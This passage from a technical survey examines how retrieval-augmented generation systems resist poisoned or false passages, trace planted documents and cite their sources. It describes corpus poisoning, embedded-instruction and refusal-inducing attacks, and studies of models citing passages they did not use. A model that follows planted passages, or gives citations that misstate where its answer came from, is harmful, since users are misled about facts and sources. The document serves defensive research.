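1. Split the retrieved passages into sentences and treat each one as a claim.
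2. Use a language-inference model to find support and contradiction between claims from different sources. For the most prominent claims, also search for passages that contradict them.
3. Score each claim, then remove claims until the remaining set is as strong and consistent as possible.
4. Check whether the remaining claims are consistent enough and come from enough different websites. If so, the generator writes its answer from them. If not, it ignores the documents and answers from parametric knowledge.

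The score of a claim c is:

s(c) = log(1 + n(c)) + α × trust(c) + β × r(c)

In this formula, n(c) is the number of claims that support c, trust(c) is a rough rating of the website, and r(c) is the retrieval score. The weights α and β are small enough that agreement between sources matters most. The 1931 claims in A and C would each have one supporting claim and the 1937 claim in B would have none, so the first term would be 0.69 for the true claims and 0 for the false one.

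To test the method, Eletter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini insert factual errors into passages for four sets of questions that call for long answers. They then scored how well the answers' individual claims matched the evidence. These are GPT-4o-mini's average scores out of 100:

| Method | Half the passages false | All passages false |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 53.9 | 39.9 |
| RobustRAG | 49.8 | 29.2 |
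| TrustRAG | 57.9 | 39.6 |
| Astute RAG | 70.2 | 64.9 |
| MIRAGE | 83.4 | 78.0 |

When half the passages were false, MIRAGE was the only one of these methods that scored higher than the model did without any documents (75.9). It also scored higher than ordinary RAG on clean passages (87.6 versus 85.3). The comparison puts RobustRAG at a disadvantage, because its guarantee doesn't extend to sets in which half the passages are false.

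When every passage was false, MIRAGE rejected the documents for all questions, so its score of 78.0 reflects what GPT-4o-mini already knew. When half the passages were false, it rejected the documents for about half of the questions. This fallback works well on topics that the model knows, and these test sets evidently contain many of them. For a question about the Ostrel Bridge, the model would have to guess or admit that it doesn't know. The requirement for several websites could also cause trouble in a company's private collection, where every document may come from the same place.

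The false passages may also have been unusually easy to detect. GPT-4o-mini altered each passage separately, so the errors would often have contradicted each other. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that MIRAGE may treat coordinated misinformation as trustworthy when it is repeated across sources. The groups of agreeing passages that Lee and Kim planted would be a harder test.

### When honest passages are in the minority

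Voting, contradiction graphs and the attention filter all depend on accurate passages outnumbering false ones, as does Astute RAG when the model has no knowledge of its own. If most retrieved passages are false, no method can reliably identify the truth from those passages alone, and Xiang and colleagues point out that a human reader couldn't either.

A large collection doesn't guarantee that accurate passages will outnumber false ones, because only the passages that address the question count. Most of the ordinary questions that Zhang, Chen and colleagues examined had fewer than three passages supporting the correct answer. If two passages support the correct answer and none contradict it, replacing one with a false passage produces a tie. A simple majority vote therefore couldn't guarantee the correct answer to most of those questions if even one passage were replaced.

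A majority can also be wrong without an attacker. If a company raised its prices last week, one page may give the new price while nine older pages give the previous one. A vote would select the outdated price, and a contradiction graph would remove the correct page because it disagrees with the others. Copying creates a similar problem, since five websites that repeat one misprinted guidebook count as five votes instead of one. MIRAGE's requirement for several websites wouldn't help, because the copies are on different sites.

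Additional information can sometimes settle such cases. Dates would help with the prices, and an operator who knows that the engineering survey is authoritative could give C more weight than B and B2 together. But Xiang and colleagues ignore ranks and timestamps because attackers can manipulate them. ReliabilityRAG uses ranks despite this risk, so its protection depends on how well the search engine resists manipulation.

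### Training the generator on flawed passages

The methods so far all work around a generator that relies too heavily on the passages it is given. Developers can also fine-tune the generator on questions with flawed passages, so that it learns to use documents more selectively. Tran and colleagues describe several such methods. RAAT (2024) trains the generator on several types of realistic retrieval error. RbFT (2025) teaches it to recognise defective documents and extract whatever is still useful from them. Other methods from 2025 use preference training, similar to METEORA's, to reward reasoning that correctly resolves a conflict between a document and the model's own knowledge.

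The choice of training examples may matter as much as the method. Tran and colleagues cite evidence from other text models that properties of the training data can predict how well a model withstands attacks. For example, a generator trained only on irrelevant passages has not been trained to handle passages that are on topic but wrong.

In InstructRAG, a model writes explanations of how the correct answer follows from the passages. Developers can use these explanations for fine-tuning or put them in the prompt as examples. Shen and colleagues tested the prompt version on Natural Questions, with instructions embedded in the top-ranked passage. GPT-4o-mini scored 49.4% under this attack, compared with 31.2% for ordinary RAG, but it scored almost 12 points lower than ordinary RAG when there was no attack. Llama-3.2-3B scored only 13.8% under attack, compared with 37.4% with no defence. Fine-tuning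 might help the smaller model more than examples in a prompt, but this experiment didn't test that.

Even good training does not give a generator the opening date of an obscure bridge. If most of the passages in its training examples were accurate, the generator may have learned only to follow the majority, and it would then answer 1937 when given A, B and B2.

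## Can a reader tell which evidence produced the answer?

Suppose a system answers that the Ostrel Bridge opened in 1937 and cites page B. Developers might call this system interpretable because it shows its evidence, but the word covers at least four different questions:

| Question | Answer for the bridge | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Which passages did the system select? | A, B and C | Look at the prompt |
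| Why did it select them? | They were the most similar to the question | Look at the selection step |
| Which of them changed the answer? | B | Change the passages and run the generator again |
| Are they true? | A and C are, B isn't | Compare them with evidence from elsewhere |

The first two questions are easy to answer if the operator keeps records. METEORA, for example, compares passages with its written rationales, so a rationale is part of the reason for a selection. But a passage selected for a clear reason can still have no effect on the answer.

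Most systems use citations to show where an answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) separates two properties of a citation. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to write it. For example, a model may write that Berlin is the capital of Germany because it learned this in training, and then look for a passage that supports the statement. The resulting citation is correct but not faithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

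The citation of B passes both tests, since B gives the year as 1937 and the generator wrote 1937 because of B. The answer is still wrong because B is wrong, and neither test checks whether B is correct.

### Removing a passage to see what changes

An experimenter can find out whether B changed the answer by removing it and running the generator again. For an answer a, a question q and a set of passages S, the effect of passage p is:

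effect(p) = P(a | q, S) − P(a | q, S without p)

With invented probabilities for the answer 1937, the results might be:

| Passages in the prompt | P(1937) | Effect of the removed passage |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.60 | – |
| B and C | 0.70 | −0.10 for A |
| A and C | 0.02 | 0.58 for B |
| A and B | 0.70 | −0.10 for C |

B is responsible for the answer, while A and C made it less likely.

Removing B also shortens the prompt and moves the other passages, which might affect the answer. Replacing B with an irrelevant passage of similar length avoids most of that problem. Duplicating B instead tests whether repetition gives a claim more weight.

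Removing one passage at a time can miss the cause entirely. Suppose the attacker has also planted B2, and the generator reads A, B and B2:

| Passages in the prompt | P(1937) |
|---|---|
| A, B and B2 | 0.90 |
| A and B2 | 0.90 |
| A and B | 0.90 |
| A | 0.02 |

Removing B changes nothing because B2 still gives the same year, and removing B2 changes nothing because B does. Each planted page therefore has a measured effect of zero, even though together they account for nearly all of the probability. The same thing happens with passages that weren't planted. If the generator reads A and C and answers 1931, either passage may be enough by itself.

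### Many random removals

Testing every combination of passages would solve this problem, but there are usually too many. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate the effects from a small random sample instead. Their method works on sentences:

1. Generate an answer from the full text.
2. Remove a random selection of sentences, keeping each one with a probability of one half, and record how probable the original answer is now. Repeat this, for example, 32 times.
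3. Convert each probability P to a logit, log(P / (1 − P)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which sentences were present. The weight of each sentence is its score.

The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. It is also why one example needed only 32 runs for a text of 98 sentences, instead of the 98 runs it would have taken to remove the sentences one by one.

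In the bridge example, suppose A stays in the prompt and the method tries all four combinations of B and B2. The logit is about 2.2 when at least one planted page is present and −3.9 when neither is. An ordinary linear fit gives B and B2 a weight of about 3.0 each, so it identifies both pages. But it wrongly predicts that removing just one would lower the probability of 1937 to 0.66. The true figure is 0.90, because one page is enough.

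Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on summaries and two sets of questions, using two small models. Removing the sentences it scored highest made the original answer much less probable, and ContextCite matched or beat every alternative on this test. One alternative, which scored sentences by the model's attention to them, did nearly as well with Llama-3-8B but poorly with Phi-3-mini. Defences that use attention to find a dominant passage, such as the filter in "What can be done when some retrieved passages may be false?", may therefore also work poorly with some models.

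The method also reveals causes that a citation can't. If the generator misreads passage G and answers with the year the ferry started, no passage supports the answer, so no citation would be correct. Removing sentences would still show that G caused the mistake.

To look for planted text, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite on answers that embedded instructions had changed. It ranked the instructions as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time. But every answer that depends on the documents has a most influential sentence, even when the answer is true, so a person still has to read that sentence and decide whether it was planted. A wrong year is harder to recognise than an order to ignore other sources.

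Giving Llama-3-8B only the most influential sentences helped it judge whether its own answers were correct, and its scores improved when it answered again from those sentences. Both tests used ordinary text, however. With page B in the prompt, the most influential sentence would be the false one, so the model would probably judge its wrong answer correct and then repeat it.

### What happens when one passage changes

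Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, removed, replaced or duplicated one of five retrieved passages on questions from HotpotQA. They used 200 questions for Qwen-3 8B and 100 for GPT-5.2. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Change | Qwen-3 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 69.0 |
| Passage removed | 28.5 | 48.0 |
| Passage replaced | 27.0 | 49.0 |
| Passage duplicated | 58.5 | 67.0 |

Without one of its passages, Qwen-3 8B lost about half of its correct answers and scored not far above the 22% it got with no passages at all. Jain and Vedam preferred to change a passage that the model said it had used and that annotators had marked as necessary, so these effects are not those of a typical passage.

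Duplicating the passage hardly affected accuracy, but it sometimes changed the model's stated confidence. On a question comparing two musical acts, Qwen-3 8B gave the same correct answer before and after the duplication, but its confidence fell from 0.9 to 0.5.

Jain and Vedam also looked for redundant passages, using 51 questions for which the system had retrieved at least two of the necessary passages. Removing one lowered answer F1 by 0.21 or 0.19 on average, depending on which, and removing both lowered it by 0.49. For seven questions (13.7%), removing either passage alone didn't change the answer, but removing both made it wrong. In one of these, the model had to identify a book series, and either of two articles was enough. Removing only one passage at a time would have suggested that neither article mattered.

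Such cases seem to be a minority. On average, removing both passages did only 0.046 more damage than removing the more harmful one alone. But HotpotQA questions are written to need two different facts, so their passages should overlap less than pages about a simple date. An attacker who plants five versions of the same claim creates far more redundancy.

Jain and Vedam say their results show how sensitive the answer is to changes in the prompt, but don't prove what caused it inside the model. Sensitivity is arguably the right measure for an operator who wants to know whether deleting page B would fix the answer.

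### Tracing a wrong answer to the planted document

When someone reports a wrong answer, the operator knows which answer to investigate and can search the whole collection for its source. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced the first system for this, RAGForensics. It starts from the question and the reported answer:

1. Retrieve the top k passages for the question.
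2. Ask a language model whether each passage tries to produce the reported answer, and tell it to ignore whether that answer is true.
3. Set aside the passages it flags and retrieve replacements.
4. Stop when k passages have passed the check.

The last two steps matter because planted pages may rank just below the cutoff. If the operator deleted only B, B2 could take its place.

Across three attacks and three datasets, RAGForensics classified at least 97.4% of passages correctly. It missed at most 3.2% of the planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the benign ones. It also remained effective when the attacker added to the planted text either the correct answer or a sentence saying that the text would lead to the correct answer.

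A wrong answer may also come from the model's parametric knowledge. To check for this, the operator can remove the flagged passages and ask the question again. If the answer stays the same, those passages probably didn't cause it.

RAGForensics did much worse against attacks that make the system refuse to answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, found that it missed between 54% and 87% of the planted texts in four such attacks on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. They think the instructions in those texts misled the model doing the checking.

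Their own system, RAGOrigin, calculates a score instead of asking a model for a verdict. It first decides how far down the ranking to look, by running the generator on successive groups of k passages until at least half of the groups no longer produce the wrong answer. Each passage u in that range then gets a responsibility score:

score(u) = (similarity + relevance + influence) / 3

RAGOrigin measures each passage's similarity, relevance and influence. Similarity is the retriever's score for the passage. Relevance is how well a small language model can predict the question from the passage, and influence is how well it can predict the wrong answer from the passage and the question. Each is expressed in standard deviations from the mean. RAGOrigin then splits the passages into two groups by score and flags the higher-scoring group.

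A, B and C would have similar values on the first two measures for the wrong answer 1937, since they all address the question. Only influence would separate B from the others.

RAGOrigin was 97% to 100% accurate for all nine attacks on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. After the operator removed the flagged passages, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. Each investigation took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs and cost no more than $0.0004 in model fees.

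Both systems depend on someone noticing the error. The tests started with answers the experimenters knew were wrong, but a person who asks when the Ostrel Bridge opened usually doesn't know the date. The false answer may mislead many people before one of them checks it. Tran and colleagues therefore describe tracing methods as still largely diagnostic rather than preventive.

The error report also has to be honest, which the RAGOrigin paper states as an assumption. RAGForensics looks for passages that support the reported answer, whether or not that answer is true. If an attacker reported the correct answer, 1931, as an error, RAGForensics would presumably flag A and C, and an operator who deleted flagged passages automatically would remove the evidence for the correct answer. A person should therefore check the reported answer against another source before deleting anything.

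A newer method doesn't need a report. TRACE, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, present, runs before the generator answers. (It is unrelated to *TRACE the Evidence*, which builds reasoning chains.) For each token in a retrieved passage, it measures how strongly a small change would affect the probability that the model continues with "Yes, the answer is:". With x_i as the token's vector and y as that phrase:

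influence(x_i) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖, with the gradient taken with respect to x_i

TRACE marks words as suspects if they have a strong influence in several passages. It then repeats the measurement with each suspect in place of the phrase, and raises an alarm if influential words again recur across passages. The recurring words often include the attacker's answer.

With a sensitive detection setting, TRACE detected 95–100% of PoisonedRAG attacks on three small models, compared with 85–99% for RAGForensics. With Llama-3.1-8B, TRACE took about 1.2 seconds per question, compared with 9 for RAGForensics. With a more balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions.

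TRACE raises more false alarms when genuine passages agree. Chen and colleagues collected 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, and TRACE raised an alarm in 39% of those tests. It looks for words that recur in at least three or four passages, so it should miss a single planted page such as B. All the attacks in the experiment used five planted documents per question. TRACE also needs access to the model's parameters, which rules out most commercial models.

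### Do citations show what the model used?

Producing a citation takes much less computation than an experiment that removes evidence, since the model writes the citation along with the answer. Some systems instead add citations in a separate step after the answer is finished. Wallat and colleagues point out that such citations are unfaithful by design, because a search done afterwards can't have influenced the answer.

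They also tested Command R+, which its developer had trained for RAG and which writes its citations while answering. They copied a short phrase, usually two to four tokens, from a cited statement into another passage and ran the model again. When the model had originally identified the other passage as relevant but hadn't cited it, it now cited that passage for the same statement 57% of the time. When the other passage was chosen at random, the model cited it 12% of the time.

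*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with an open model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the television episode, even though the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

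As a control, they also ran the same prompt without the copied words and counted how often the model still cited the passage. For passages the model hadn't cited, this rate is zero by definition, because the prompt is the same as in the original run. The control matters more for passages the model had already cited for another sentence. Those passages appeared anywhere among the citations 79–90% of the time with the copied words and 100% of the time without them.

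Khan and Bhuyan compared the basic model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning. All four read the same five passages and couldn't search. The citation moved to the altered passage in this share of cases, in percent:

| Dataset | Source of passages | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
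| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Training to search didn't improve the citations. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth. The lack of improvement is consistent with the agents' rewards, which don't depend on citations. The experiment could have missed differences smaller than about seven points, and the agents might cite differently when they choose their own searches.

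Khan and Bhuyan's test shows how often copying four words of an answer into a passage can move the citation to that passage. They conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia questions, but a model whose citation moves in the test may have used the right passage in the original run. They also mention another interpretation, that a model instructed to answer from the passages is reasonably citing one that now contains the words of its answer. They haven't checked individual cases to see which interpretation fits better.

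The 57% and 14% figures don't show that newer models cite more faithfully, either. The two studies used different models and copied phrases of different lengths, and Wallat and colleagues counted only the cases in which the original statement reappeared.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examined a model's internal workings, and its results broadly agree with these tests. The study used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the output. It identified the components of Llama-3.1-8B that determine whether the model adds a citation. Those decisions relied heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the passage and the answer mention the same person or thing.

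Choosing citations by matching words could make a false answer look better sourced than it is. Suppose passage B wrongly gives 1937 as the year the bridge opened, and passage E gives 1937 as the year it was repainted. A model that took the opening year from B might cite E, and if E came from the town's official records, the false date would seem to have an official source.

### Asking the model to explain itself

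A system can also ask the generator which passages it used. The RAGForensics experiments tested this as a simple way to trace planted text. The generator's explanations omitted 17% to 33% of PoisonedRAG's planted texts, but at most 2% of the texts with embedded instructions.

Part of that gap may be harmless. When five planted texts make the same claim, an answer can cite just two of them and still be accurate about where it came from. But an operator who deleted only those two would leave the other three in the collection.

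Longer explanations have a similar weakness. According to earlier research summarised by Wallat and colleagues, models depend heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks, but for others they would have given the same answer without it. As with passages, a reader can tell which is happening only by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Do explanations help readers catch a false source?

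Explanations are useful because they give a reader something to check. A citation might lead to an anonymous web page, and a chain of facts shows which fact to look up. Explanations may also make tracing more effective by helping readers find errors, since RAGForensics and RAGOrigin can't start until someone has found one.

Conversely, evidence may make people trust an answer more than they should. A reader who follows the citation to B will find a page that gives the year as 1937, so the citation passes a careful check. Attackers can increase this trust by making their pages look official. Khan and Bhuyan add that a citation can pass this check even if the answer came from somewhere else.

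Which effect is stronger probably depends on the kind of mistake. Checking a citation shows the reader when a passage doesn't support the answer, as with the Batman episode. It helps little when the passage supports the answer but is false, unless the reader has some reason to distrust the source.

None of these experiments shows whether readers can tell which evidence produced an answer, because they tested only models. Wallat and colleagues argue that unfaithful citations lead to misplaced trust, but leave the effect on users to future research. The annotators who reviewed METEORA's flagging instructions judged individual passages and did not have to decide whether to believe a finished answer.

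A proper test would give people a mixture of true and false answers, some with citations and some without, and measure how often they accepted each kind. Without the true answers, an explanation that made readers doubt everything would look like a success. A display that includes the passages the answer contradicts would also be worth testing. A reader who sees only B cannot know that the system also retrieved a local history and an engineering survey that both give 1931.
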